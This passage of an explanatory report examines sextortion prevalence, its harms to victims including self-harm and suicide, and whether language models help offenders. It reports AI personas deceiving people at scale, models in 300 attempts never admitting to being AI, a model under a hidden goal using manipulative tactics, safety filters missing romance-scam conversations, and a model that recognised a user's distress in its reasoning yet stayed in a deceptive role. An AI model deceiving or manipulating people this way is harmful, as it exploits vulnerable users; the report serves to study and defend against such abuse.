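There are roughly 21 million Americans aged 13 to 17, so even Thorn's 6% would mean more than a million victims, compared with 80,000 reports worldwide in 2025. Part of the gap exists because those teenagers experienced the threats over many years, not just one, but under-reporting must also account for much of it. In Thorn's 2024 survey, only 24% of victims had reported the offender to a platform and 14% to the police.

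Two surveys can define sextortion the same way and still count different people if their questions differ. Finkelhor, Turner and Colburn (2022), in *Prevalence of Online Sexual Offenses Against Children in the US*, describe sextortion as a threat made to obtain money, more pictures or sexual activity, but they measured it with a single question about threatened sharing.

None of these series measures the share of cases that involve AI. In 2025 NCMEC recorded 1.5 million reports with some connection to generative AI, but more than 1.1 million of them came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in data for training AI models. NCMEC doesn't publish how many of its sextortion reports involved AI. The closest available figure is from Thorn's 2024 survey, in which 13% of victims said the offender had made a deepfake of them. This is a single survey result that depends on what victims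 believed, and it covers only images. A victim would have little way of knowing whether a language model had written the messages.

The rise in reports isn't evidence of AI use, because boys were already contacting NCMEC about financial blackmail in early 2022, months before ChatGPT made chatbots widely available.

### Fear, shame and isolation

Blackmail leaves victims afraid that their images will be shared, even if that never happens. In the 10-country survey, a Polish woman in her late twenties or early thirties said she was "terrified" that more people would see the material. Others wrote that they no longer trusted partners, and an American woman said she had begun drinking more heavily to suppress the shame.

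*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* reports how the abuse affected 3,189 victims. Each described their most significant experience, which could be any kind of image-based abuse, so the results aren't specific to threats. Of these victims, 61% reported at least one harm, and a third said their mental health had suffered. The most common feelings were annoyance and anger.

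Men and women reported similar rates of abuse overall, but women reported worse consequences. Women were 1.7 times as likely as men to report harm to their mental health, and twice as likely to say the offender had abused them in other ways. Men more often said they were fine with what had happened, or found it funny or flattering. Some of this difference may be because men feel less able to admit harm, but the circumstances also differed. Women were more likely to name a current partner as the offender, and blocking an account doesn't stop abuse by someone the victim lives with.

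A substantial minority of victims seemed unharmed. Of the 274 people who described the effects in their own words, about three-quarters said there were none, often because nobody else had seen the picture. This group isn't typical of victims, because the survey had no "no impact" option and people who felt none had to write it in. Still, a parent or counsellor shouldn't assume that every victim is traumatised.

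Fletcher, Tzani and Ioannou, in *Consequences of online sextortion on victims*, analysed written answers from 99 victims of sextortion and two accounts from the media. A main theme was low self-esteem leading to depression, with feelings of hopelessness. Victims who volunteer for such a study may have suffered more than others, so it can't show how common these feelings are.

Shame also keeps victims away from people who could help. In the 10-country survey, 31% of victims had told no one and made no report, and another 16% declined to answer. Among the young victims in Thorn's 2024 survey, 22% had deleted apps and 18% had closed an account. Deleting apps or closing accounts can stop the messages, but it may also cut a teenager off from friends.

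In the same survey, 12% of victims knew that the offender had spread the image or personal information about them, and 5% had experienced stalking or physical harm. Among LGBTQ+ victims, 26% said the offender had carried out a threat, compared with 13% of other victims.

Financial losses are harder to measure. Thorn found that 10% of male victims and 6% of female victims had paid, but it doesn't report how much, and NCMEC counts reports rather than money lost. The Canadian teenager's loss of nearly $2,000 may not be typical.

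### Self-harm and suicide

Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide, or is worried about someone else, can call or text 988 at any time. People in other countries can contact a local crisis line or emergency services. Children and families facing sextortion can get help from NCMEC at 1-800-843-5678. The blackmailer is responsible for the crime, and victims can get help even if they have sent a picture or paid.

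In Thorn's 2024 survey, 15% of young victims said they had physically hurt themselves in response to the sextortion. The figure was 28% among LGBTQ+ victims and 10% among other victims, though only 78 LGBTQ+ victims answered. These figures may include both victims who hurt themselves because the offender demanded it and victims who did so out of distress. Thorn's published figures don't separate the two groups.

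According to the Cyberbullying Research Center, sextortion victims in Patchin and Hinduja's 2025 survey of teenagers were nine times as likely as other teenagers to have seriously considered suicide, nearly 12 times as likely to have made a plan and more than 19 times as likely to have made an attempt. The AP and FRONTLINE mistakenly reported the ninefold figure as the one for attempts.

These are strong associations, but a survey taken at one point in time can't show that sextortion is the cause. A teenager who was already depressed or lonely may be easier for an offender to manipulate. Abuse at home or bullying could make both sextortion and suicidal thoughts more likely. A few careless respondents who answer yes to everything can also inflate the link between two uncommon experiences. The ratios compare victims with other teenagers, so a high ratio doesn't mean that most victims attempt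 suicide.

Still, the threats plausibly contribute to suicide. Patchin and Hinduja point to shame, loss of control and the constant fear that the images will appear. They also point to worries about parents and the law, which discourage young people from asking for help. Suicide usually has more than one cause, and a sudden threat can be especially dangerous for someone who was already struggling.

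NCMEC knows of at least three dozen teenage boys in the United States who died by suicide after financial sextortion. Paul Raffile, a cybersecurity analyst whom FRONTLINE cites, has counted more than 60 such deaths worldwide among people under 18 since the end of 2021. The two counts probably overlap, and both are likely too low, since a death is included only if someone discovers the blackmail and links it to the death. Neither covers adults, or young people whose blackmailers wanted images or obedience instead of money. Known deaths are few compared with the number of reports, and the great majority of victims survive.

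### After an image is sent

*Adolescent Responses to Coercive Requests for Sexual Images* (Jones, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) examines whether victims who give in to pressure for an image fare worse than those who don't. The researchers surveyed 6,204 Americans aged 18 to 28 about their experiences before age 18. They recruited through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and deliberately sought people who had experienced image-based abuse, so the survey can't show how common such abuse is.

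The main analysis covers 1,886 incidents in which someone used threats or strong pressure to get a sexual image, and 91% of the victims were female. Only 13% of the incidents involved a threat, so the results mostly describe the pressure that can come before sextortion.

Victims sent an image in 56% of the incidents. They said the incident had affected them significantly in 34% of those cases, compared with 15% of cases in which they hadn't sent one. Victims who had sent an image had 2.7 times the odds of having thought about hurting themselves, and were also more likely to have skipped school or seen a doctor or counsellor. They were less likely to have told anyone before they turned 18 (24% compared with 32%).

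Sending the image may not have caused the difference in consequences. Among those who sent one, 42% of incidents had lasted a month or more, compared with 17% among those who didn't, and a dating partner was more often responsible. Prolonged pressure from a boyfriend could make a girl both more likely to send a picture and more distressed, whatever happened to the picture afterwards. Jones and colleagues accounted for the length of the incident and the relationship when they examined who sent images, but not when they compared the consequences.

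By the time of the survey, when the respondents were 23 on average, the difference in mood had disappeared. Of those who had given in to the pressure as teenagers and sent an image, 14% had high levels of depressive symptoms, compared with 15% of those who had refused. The survey didn't compare them with people who had never faced such pressure, so both groups could still have been worse off than their peers.

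## What could a language model add to the coercion?

A language model could write an offender's messages in fluent English or Spanish, keep a false identity consistent, tailor messages to each target and carry on many conversations at once. This would mainly save the offender work, because threatening to expose someone takes little skill and blackmailers frightened victims this way long before chatbots became common. Experiments show that language models can win people's trust and influence what they do, but they involved friendly chats, charity appeals and politics rather than blackmail.

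### Fluent writing in the target's language

Poor language skills limit whom an offender can deceive, and a language model removes much of that limit. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed people from romance-baiting operations for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025). In these operations, scammers build affection over weeks and then steer the victim into a fake investment. Workers there used a chatbot to write to victims in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian.

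Teenagers who speak a language that few offenders know may therefore lose the most protection. English speakers probably lose less, since many of the known offenders are in Nigeria, where English is the official language.

A language model's fluency helps an offender most before the target has sent a picture, when a clumsy sentence could give him away. It adds little to the threat itself, because an offender who can paste in a threat that already works has little reason to generate a new one. eSafety has published real threats that victims passed on, and they are short, repetitive and sometimes misspelt. In *Trends in Financial Sextortion* (2024), an analysis of CyberTipline reports, Thorn and NCMEC found that blackmailers often repeated the claim that exposure would ruin the victim's life.

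This repetition also helps defenders. A statement in the Australian Institute of Criminology's *New research highlights nature of sexual extortion experiences among Australian adolescents* describes the same stolen profile photos and opening scripts turning up repeatedly. eSafety wants platforms to use language analysis to spot well-known coercion scripts. Having a model reword the messages for each target would make the scripts harder to recognise, although the stolen photos would still match.

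### A consistent persona over many days

Someone who runs several false identities can easily forget what they have told whom. A language model can work without fatigue from a record of the conversation.

*Victim as a Service* (2025) shows how long such a persona can last, though its language models played potential victims as a defensive measure, to keep scammers talking. Over seven weeks in mid-2025, the personas engaged 568 scammer accounts. Conversations with at least 10 turns lasted 7.8 days on average, and the longest ran to 487 messages over 46 days. People supervised the system and approved sensitive steps such as sending a photograph, so the study didn't test a model working alone. The scammers also had a reason to keep talking, since they hoped to be paid.

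The stamina to keep up a deception matters in a romance scam, or when an adult grooms a child over months. It matters much less in financial sextortion, which can go from first contact to a demand within hours, because most people can keep a story straight for that long.

A persona may also have to appear on camera, which a language model can't do but other AI tools can help with. The scam workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed described face-swapping in brief video calls as routine, and eSafety warns that offenders already use face-swapping and voice cloning. So a short video call is weaker proof of identity than it used to be, though a new contact who always avoids video calls is still suspicious.

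### Messages fitted to the target

Blackmailers already personalise their threats, as Ayomide did when he mentioned the Canadian boy's mother. A language model could go through years of a target's posts in seconds and pick out interests to mention or relationships to exploit. But it can only use what the offender can see, so a private account with a hidden friends list limits it as much as it limits a person.

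Researchers disagree about how much tailoring improves persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) contrasts a 2024 study, in which AI-written messages were significantly more persuasive when matched to the reader's psychological profile, with a 2025 study that found only small effects. For a blackmailer, the most useful personal details are the names of people whose opinion the victim cares about, and he can often find these without a psychological profile.

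A chatbot can also get people to reveal things they haven't posted. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 adults to chat with ordinary chatbots or with ones designed to collect personal information. More than 90% of those who talked to the information-seeking chatbots revealed personal information, compared with 24% of people given an optional form.

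The bluntest chatbots collected the most personal information, but people often gave them false answers. A more sympathetic version collected less than the blunt ones but more than an ordinary chatbot, and participants thought it was about as trustworthy as the ordinary one. Participants knew they were talking to software and mostly revealed facts such as their age, hobbies and country, which is very different from sending a nude picture. Still, the result suggests that feeling comfortable in a conversation is poor evidence that it is safe.

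### Many conversations at once

A language model's most important contribution is probably volume, because most people a blackmailer contacts never reply. Ayomide followed hundreds of men and boys to find a few who would chat, and each conversation took time. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, point out that the speed and low cost of language models could matter even if they were no more convincing than people. They add that a model doesn't face the social and emotional consequences that discourage people from deceiving others.

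The table below uses invented numbers for one offender in one week. The number of victims who pay equals the number of conversations times the share that end in payment.

| Invented example | Conversations | Share ending in payment | Victims who pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working without AI | 20 | 5% | 1 |
| Without AI, but twice as persuasive | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| With a language model, equally persuasive | 200 | 5% | 10 |
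| With a language model, half as persuasive | 200 | 2.5% | 5 |
| With a language model, but account limits allow only 40 conversations | 40 | 5% | 2 |

If the average harm per conversation stays the same, total harm grows in proportion to the number of conversations. Even a model that persuaded people less well than the offender could increase total harm by holding more conversations. In this example, limiting the accounts prevents four-fifths of the AI-assisted harm, and the platform doesn't have to identify any machine-written messages.

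In practice, the yield would probably fall as an offender ran out of receptive targets. He might also have to handle the threats and payments himself, which would limit how many victims he could blackmail at once.

Each conversation also needs an account that can reach the target. *Victim as a Service* could generate as many messages as it needed, but the cost and trouble of managing phones and SIM cards limited it to eight WhatsApp accounts, which its personas had to share. Half of the scammer accounts it engaged were less than about two months old. This may mean scammers keep losing and replacing accounts, in which case making new accounts harder to open would slow them down.

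The offender also needs a way to receive the money. *Traces of Abuse* reports no known effect of generative AI on this stage. Payment apps, gift-card sellers and cryptocurrency exchanges can therefore still interrupt the crime, whether or not the offender used a language model to write his messages.

### The romance-baiting study

Gressel and colleagues provide the closest evidence on whether AI can handle a scammer's conversations. Between 2022 and 2025, they interviewed five victims and 145 insiders from scam operations, mostly in Southeast Asian compounds. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

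In one Myanmar operation with about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding victims and winning their trust. They followed detailed playbooks, and once a victim trusted them, they had to pass the victim to senior staff, who went after the money. The study treats their work as something AI could readily take over, but the 87% figure comes from a single operation.

The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said workers used a commercial chatbot every day, mainly to translate messages, improve their style and draft replies. Fewer than 35% described early trials of further automation, such as one worker using AI to answer several victims at once. Nobody reported an operation that had fully automated trust-building, and trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for the models. The researchers expect that to change as prices fall, but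 they think people will keep control of the final stage, because one mistake there can waste weeks of preparation.

They then compared an AI agent, a program built around language models that could hold and restart conversations, with human operators. For seven days, each participant texted one AI partner and one human partner on WhatsApp, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. Participants believed both partners were people. The human operators worked at a university and had six hours of training in scammers' tactics. All conversations stayed platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

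Of the 22 participants who finished, 46% installed the app for the AI and 18% for the human. They also trusted the AI partner more overall (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest in emotional trust and the feeling of connection. The AI also scored higher on perceived reliability and on trust specific to online communication, but those differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Participants sent the AI between 70% and 80% of their messages. One said the conversation was "almost addictive", and another said the AI made him feel heard. The AI sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, but people accepted its excuses. Some briefly suspected it wasn't human, but nearly all of them decided it was. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants could tell which one, probably because they now saw its odd moments differently.

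The difference in compliance is about six people. The human and the AI recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, so some participants may have preferred one app. Another 10 people dropped out before the end, for reasons the researchers say were unrelated to the study. The AI did better than briefly trained university staff who were chatting as part of their jobs, whereas professional scammers have months of practice and, in many compounds, face violence if they fail.

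In a separate test, researchers asked models from three companies, each playing a human character, whether they were AI. They asked in several ways, and none of the 300 attempts produced an admission. Asking an online contact "Are you a bot?" is therefore not a reliable check.

The researchers also tested whether commercial safety filters would detect the scam. They had a language model write 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations covering first contact and trust-building, and experts checked 40% of them for realism. For comparison, they created tax scams, online-shopping scams and ordinary chats in a similar way. They counted a conversation as flagged if the filter flagged at least one message.

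| % of conversations flagged (Gressel and colleagues) | Meta's filter | OpenAI's filter | Google's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance-baiting | 2.0 | 18.8 | 1.6 |
| Tax scam | 97.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Online-shopping scam | 75.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The study nevertheless reports a detection rate of zero for romance-baiting, because the researchers found that every message the filters had flagged was harmless. OpenAI's filter, for example, had classified a friendly joke as harassment.

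The tax scam conversations, on which Meta's result was much better, contained urgent, threatening language. A similar filter might therefore detect a sextortion threat, though the study didn't test one. But by the time the offender made a threat, he would usually have the picture. If he typed the threat himself, it would never pass through an AI company's filter.

### How far this applies to sextortion

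Sending a nude picture is a much bigger step than installing an app, because it can put a person at risk for years. The participants in the week-long study were also adults, most with university degrees, who had agreed to keep talking, whereas a teenager can ignore or block a stranger at any point. Teenagers may be easier to deceive than these adults, but the study can't show that.

The participants did what the AI asked because they liked and trusted it. Victims send a first image for much the same reasons in slow grooming and in romance scams that later turn into blackmail. Financial sextortion leaves less time for trust to grow, and after the threat, victims comply out of fear. They may pay a blackmailer they dislike and distrust because they believe he has the picture and might share it.

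Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat coercion as separate from manipulation because coercion forcibly restricts a person's choices. For a study of one of Google's own models, they recruited 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. About two-thirds discussed public policy, investments or health supplements with the model, and the rest read fixed information cards. In the policy conversations, appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in what people believed or did. Fear may still work in sextortion, because a blackmailer can carry out his threat, whereas participants could dismiss a frightening argument about a policy without any consequences.

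In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained manipulative tactics when the researchers explicitly told it to manipulate people, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. The extra manipulation often made no significant difference to the outcome. The model was much more effective in finance than in health, so success on one subject didn't predict success on another. The experiments didn't cover romance or companionship.

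### Can AI persuade better than people?

Language models can be significantly more persuasive than people, at least in text conversations with paid volunteers. Jones and Bergen considered this unclear in 2024, but much larger experiments have since shown it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several groups of people across 18,978 conversations. On political issues, AI moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had prepared and could win cash prizes.

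Much of this advantage seems to have come from the length and speed of the AI's replies. It replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers restricted the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. An offender posing as a teenage girl can't send long, fact-filled messages instantly without arousing suspicion, so a model in that role would probably lose much of the advantage it had in political arguments.

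AI was also better than professional fundraisers at persuading people to donate money. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. This experiment wasn't repeated with the AI slowed down, so it's unclear whether its advantage depended on speed.

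Among people whom the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on a new decision about donating was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading offers little protection against sextortion, because an offender has to persuade someone only once.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which a conversation with AI made people 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign real petitions. All eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment worked, with fairly small differences between them. The researchers suggest that the main obstacle to using AI this way may be getting people to engage at all. In sextortion, too, limiting how easily strangers can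 reach teenagers may do more than trying to block particular persuasion techniques.

The effect on signing was mostly among people who already supported the cause. If requests for intimate images work similarly, a language model would mostly influence people already inclined to send one, such as a teenager enjoying a flirtation. Signing a petition is a much smaller step than sending an intimate image, though, and no experiment could ethically test whether the two work similarly.

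## Are offenders using language models for sextortion?

Some offenders probably use language models for sextortion, but most of the published evidence concerns other crimes. AI developers have caught romance and investment scammers using language models to write messages and play false personas. Australia's eSafety Commissioner says blackmailers also use generative AI, but doesn't say how many. Accounts of sextortion that specify how offenders used AI usually describe its use for pictures or video, and seldom for the conversation with the victim.

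### What AI developers have caught

OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, have evidence that victims and police usually lack, because scammers' instructions and the resulting text pass through the companies' systems. But each company sees only its own service and can describe only the accounts it has caught. The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers the most notable and novel cases the company has found, so it can't show how common each crime is.

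OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) divides a typical scam into three stages. The scammer contacts the target (the "ping"), provokes an emotion such as excitement or panic (the "zing"), and then extracts money or valuable information (the "sting"). Financial sextortion follows the same order, but the offender uses emotion twice, first attraction to get the picture and then fear to get the money.

OpenAI describes later scam networks in the same way in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) and *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026). Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) covers a romance-scam bot and an extortion campaign against organisations.

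| Source | Operation | Use of the language model | How the offenders sought money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2025 | Bot for other scammers | Writing dating-app messages | Romance scams |
| Anthropic, August 2025 | Data theft that may have affected at least 17 organisations | Stealing data and writing ransom notes | Threats to expose the data |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Fake investment firms, likely run from Cambodia and Nigeria | Writing and translating messages, creating website content | Payments into fake trading platforms |
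| OpenAI, February 2026 | Fake dating agency, very likely run from Cambodia | Posing as a receptionist, drafting and translating messages for staff | Fees for "tasks" |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Network running several scams, very likely from Cambodia | Creating personas, writing and translating messages | Fake investments, gambling deposits and police fines |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | More than 20 fake dating apps from a studio in China | Holding conversations as more than 4,700 personas | Charges for continuing to chat |

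Neither company names sextortion in the scam cases from October 2025 onwards, but they could have missed it. If an offender used a chatbot only to win a boy's trust and then typed the threat himself, the developer would see what looked like a romance scam. However, OpenAI often learned how scammers using its models took the money, because they pasted in messages from the later stages too. If blackmail with nude pictures had been a large part of these operations, some sign of it would probably have turned up.

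### From flirtation to fear

The fake dating agency used AI in sexual conversations with people it was deceiving. Its social media advertisements led Indonesian men to an automated chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent them on to Telegram. There, human operators used ChatGPT alongside automated messages, and the language became increasingly sexual. A blackmailer would want much the same conversation before asking for a first picture. But these operators instead charged the men for a series of increasingly expensive "tasks" and blocked them once they had paid as much as possible.

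OpenAI believes the operation was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month. Its main evidence is what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, which the company couldn't verify. It also found that AI-generated content didn't seem to determine whether the operations in its report succeeded. A language model can't supply an audience by itself, and targeted advertising appears to have mattered a great deal for the dating agency.

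The Cambodian network that OpenAI described in July relied partly on fear. Some of its workers posed as police and told targets that they had committed serious crimes and had to pay a fine. Others held long romantic conversations under false identities. OpenAI says that organised criminal groups rarely limit themselves to one type of scam, and that its investigators routinely see them switch or combine methods.

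This makes it likely that such groups also use chatbots for sextortion, since investigators have traced child sextortion to compounds in Cambodia too. A group that already uses a chatbot for romance scams has no obvious reason to stop when it turns to blackmail. Still, this is an inference from how the groups behave, and OpenAI doesn't link this network to any sextortion victim.

In the extortion case that Anthropic reported, a criminal made real threats of exposure. The criminal used the company's coding tool to break into organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and then to write each one a ransom note. The notes set deadlines, listed the harm that publication would do and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000. Sextortion threats have the same main elements. But custom notes had some value in this case because each organisation had different finances and legal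 duties. A blackmailer doesn't need that kind of analysis to threaten a frightened teenager, and can reuse the same threat on other teenagers.

### Thousands of personas at once

The fake dating apps are the clearest evidence that criminals can already run AI personas on a large scale. During two weeks in April 2026, the personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. Anthropic counted roughly 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per person. The operators advertised the apps as fully human and instructed the personas never to admit that they were automated.

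About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make video calls and follow users on social media. Another company's AI model suggested replies for them. A user could therefore have a video call with a real person even though a machine had written many of the messages on the app. The studio still needed people for what a language model couldn't do, but not for most of the conversations.

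Anthropic found that the deception wasn't visible in any single exchange. In a few of the conversations it sampled, the model's reasoning identified the harm, including when someone had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, yet the model stayed in its role. Anthropic later banned the accounts. A developer trying to detect the early stage of sextortion would face the same difficulty in judging single exchanges, because a friendly message doesn't show what the sender plans to do with a picture.

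However, the apps made money by keeping people talking, so the studio wanted a persona that could chat for weeks. A financial blackmailer wants a picture within hours, and the case provides no evidence that a model can get one.

The 2025 bot was a smaller version of the same idea. Anthropic describes it as a Telegram service that other scammers could use to write dating-app messages. Such services make individual offenders harder to find, because the model's developer may see only the account of the person running the bot. But closing that account may cut off many scammers at once.

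AP (2026) interviewed a man in southern India who had run scams with software built on American companies' AI models. His targets included a student in Indonesia, soldiers in Iraq, a port officer in Argentina and a dairy farmer in Georgia. "Everyone is a robot there," he said in Malayalam. His account concerns scams in general, but it fits what compound workers told Gressel and colleagues about using chatbots to translate and draft messages.

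### What Yahoo Boys share with one another

Open Measures, a company that tracks harmful online content, published *‘Yahoo Boys’ Telegram Channels Adopt AI Tools and New Tactics* in October 2026. The analysis covers 6,629 posts from that year in four Telegram channels linked to Yahoo Boys. Users discussed generative AI models, face-swapping and voice cloning as ways to make scams more convincing. Some group leaders offered subscribers classes and packages of AI tools.

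The figure of 6,629 counts all the posts from these four channels in the company's data for the period, whether or not they mention AI. Ordinary subscribers can't post in the channels, so the posts are good evidence of what scammers advertise but much weaker evidence of what buyers do. People selling courses also have an incentive to exaggerate how well the tools work.

Open Measures found the channels mainly by looking for names that openly referred to Yahoo Boys, and it calls the result a partial view. Groups that hide their purpose or use other services could behave differently. The study focuses on romance and impersonation scams and mentions sextortion as a crime the network has expanded into.

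Other accounts suggest that Yahoo Boys use AI for images but take their messages from existing scripts. A writer for SecurityBrief UK, a technology news site, found shared collections of messages that scammers copy and paste when they chat with victims. The article describes AI tools only for altering faces in video calls and making fake nudes.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI has been involved in harm, includes an account of sexual blackmail. In a Telegram channel with 10,000 subscribers, a scammer explained how to make fake television news items and newspaper front pages. The fake bulletins accuse the victim of distributing nude images. The scammer also supplied sample wording, so users didn't need a language model to write the accusation. Anyone helping a victim should assume that a news clip from the blackmailer is fake, even if it looks professional.

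Reporters who have met Yahoo Boys describe similar habits. The BBC filmed about a dozen men in one room in Lagos as they traded fake profiles and scripts. Another scammer had hired a woman to appear on camera and paid $3,500 for a professional face-swapping tool. The BBC's article doesn't mention language models.

This is only weak evidence that the men didn't use language models. The reporter saw one such room and a few individual scammers, and the men in the room said they mostly ran financial and romance scams. An expensive face-swapping program is also easier to notice than a chatbot open in a browser, which someone could be using for schoolwork. But the BBC's reporting shows that offenders had ready-made scripts and people to teach them. According to AP in the Daily Sitka Sentinel, blackmail scripts and tips circulate openly online and among friends in Nigeria. A beginner who can get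 a tested script from a friend has less need for a chatbot, at least when he writes in English.

### What eSafety has warned about

In June 2026, eSafety Commissioner Julie Inman Grant said that criminals were using generative AI to create attractive, relatable characters and to improve their sextortion scripts. Her office received more than 3,300 reports of sexual extortion in 2025, 86% of them from males and 42% from men aged 18 to 24.

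eSafety didn't say how many of these cases involved AI, and its warning gives no example of a conversation that investigators had traced to a language model. Its reports come from people who saw the messages arrive but not how the offender wrote them. Elsewhere, its campaign material uses more cautious wording, saying that blackmailers use generative AI to deceive people "in some cases".

Some of the threats eSafety has published are misspelt, so at least some offenders seem to write their own. They may still have used AI earlier in the conversation, when sounding like a local girl mattered more. eSafety also still wants platforms to look for well-known coercion scripts, which suggests that many offenders aren't using a model to rewrite every message.

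In October 2025, OpenAI said that most of the scammers it had disrupted were fitting AI into existing methods, mainly to translate, write messages and produce social media content. One Cambodian operation went further, pasting in what appeared to be targets' replies and asking ChatGPT to continue the conversation as a false persona, but the basic scam was unchanged.

The accounts from eSafety and OpenAI are compatible. A blackmailer who uses AI to correct his English is still using an old method, but the scam may be harder for a target to recognise. The accounts differ mainly in emphasis, and both organisations have reasons for theirs. eSafety wants young men to be suspicious of convincing profiles, while OpenAI has a commercial interest in presenting its product's contribution to crime as limited. The field evidence supports OpenAI's description of how scammers use AI better than it supports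 any claim about a new kind of sextortion. But the fake dating apps show that scammers can use an old method on a much larger scale when software handles most of the conversation.

OpenAI also estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to carry them out. That estimate covers fraud in general rather than sextortion specifically. A teenager who has just received a sextortion threat may be too ashamed to tell anyone about it, including a chatbot, and the offender already has the picture by then.

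### Why AI-written messages are hard to trace

A manipulated picture may have visible flaws, but a message copied from a chatbot into WhatsApp is ordinary text, so the recipient can't see whether the sender typed it, translated it or pasted it from a script. Grammar doesn't reveal whether a person wrote the message, because a model can also imitate careless typing. OpenAI has also seen scammers ask for changes to a text's style, apparently to hide that AI wrote it.

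An offender who runs an open-weight model on his own computer leaves no activity for an AI company to describe in a threat report. OpenAI found a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who described influence operations that relied on locally run models. Blackmailers have less money and technical support than a state, but a small model is enough for a short flirtation. Published cases are therefore likely to over-represent offenders who use large commercial services.

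Even on commercial services, the evidence may be scattered across several companies. The studio behind the dating apps used different companies' models for conversation, suggested replies and pictures. Each company had records of only part of the operation until Anthropic shared its findings. In sextortion, the offender may also make the threat on a messaging app and take the payment somewhere else.

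A police case could provide firmer proof, because investigators could compare a suspect's chatbot history with the messages on a victim's phone and establish which ones AI had written. But they would first have to identify the suspect, and FRONTLINE reports that most sextortion crimes are never solved.

The BBC tried to trace the blackmailer who had demanded an American boy's Facebook login. He left an IP address when he used the login, and it led to a Nigerian internet service provider. The provider should have kept its user records for two years but hadn't, so the BBC couldn't identify him. Without a name, police can't search the offender's devices or ask an AI company about his account.

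Prosecutors may not need to know whether a suspect used AI to write his messages, because the threat and the demand for payment are evidence of blackmail either way. Court records could therefore omit AI use in some cases. If police forces routinely recorded whether a seized phone contained chatbot conversations about a victim, they could produce a much better estimate of how often offenders use language models than victims or AI companies can.

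### Has AI caused the rise in cases?

News reports sometimes treat AI as an established cause of the increase. The Daily Aus' *Men made 86% of sextortion reports to eSafety in 2025* mentions a "huge spike" in financial sextortion and says the spread of AI has made scams more sophisticated and exposed more people to them. This is plausible, but the fact that AI use and sextortion rose together doesn't show that AI caused the increase.

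The timing gives only limited support to the idea that language models contributed to the surge. The surge began months before ChatGPT's release, though NCMEC recorded its largest yearly increase in 2023, just after the release. Growth then slowed, even though language models were becoming much better and more widely used. AI could still have contributed, for example by helping offenders replace accounts or languages that no longer worked.

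Changes to the platforms could also explain increases in sextortion reports. In 2025, TikTok began letting users exchange images in direct messages. Reports of financial sextortion on the platform then rose sharply, according to Canadian hotline data shared with the AP. TikTok says it reminds users to share images only with people they trust, and that its messages are less attractive to criminals because they lack end-to-end encryption. The data don't prove that image sharing caused the rise, since other things may have changed at the same time. But the new feature gave offenders a way to obtain pictures without AI.

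NCMEC told AP that the spread of encryption had contributed to a 19% fall in reports in 2024. Reports could therefore fall in a year when AI-assisted abuse rises, and the reverse is also possible.

Offenders also learn from one another. Scripts are easy to find, experienced scammers take on apprentices, and a successful blackmailer may attract imitators. This could increase the number of offenders even if their writing tools didn't improve.

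Reports broken down by victims' language would allow a better test. If machine translation were driving the increase, reports should have grown fastest among victims whose languages few offenders speak. Australian and American figures are a poor test because Nigerian offenders could already write to those victims in English. Researchers would need to compare growth in, say, Finnish or Polish cases with growth in English ones, and account for differences in which apps teenagers use and how readily they report.

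## What changes when the intimate image is fabricated?

An offender who can turn an ordinary selfie into a fake nude can threaten people who have never taken an intimate picture. A fake also leaves the police with fewer clues. Some offenders use fakes to frighten victims into sending real images.

### Threats that need no first picture

Teenagers who have never sent a nude can still be threatened with a fabricated one, though some think they are safe. One 13-year-old boy told Thorn that he had never taken such a picture, so "no one would have one to threaten me with". A 15-year-old boy in the same survey thought sextortion could happen to him because the technology for making convincing deepfakes is so widely available.

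Parents and moderators may also have no warning signs to notice, such as flirting or a move to a private app. Keeping photographs private helps a little, but a classmate can take a new one, and friends and schools post pictures too. Some girls in England post less to protect themselves, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026), a report on AI-generated CSAM. The Children's Commissioner for England compared this to girls not walking home alone at night.

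People used false images for blackmail before AI. In Thorn's survey, offenders more often passed off someone else's nude as the victim's than made a deepfake. One 13-year-old girl described a bully at school who told people that a nude picture was of her. A deepfake makes the same lie more convincing because it shows the victim's own face.

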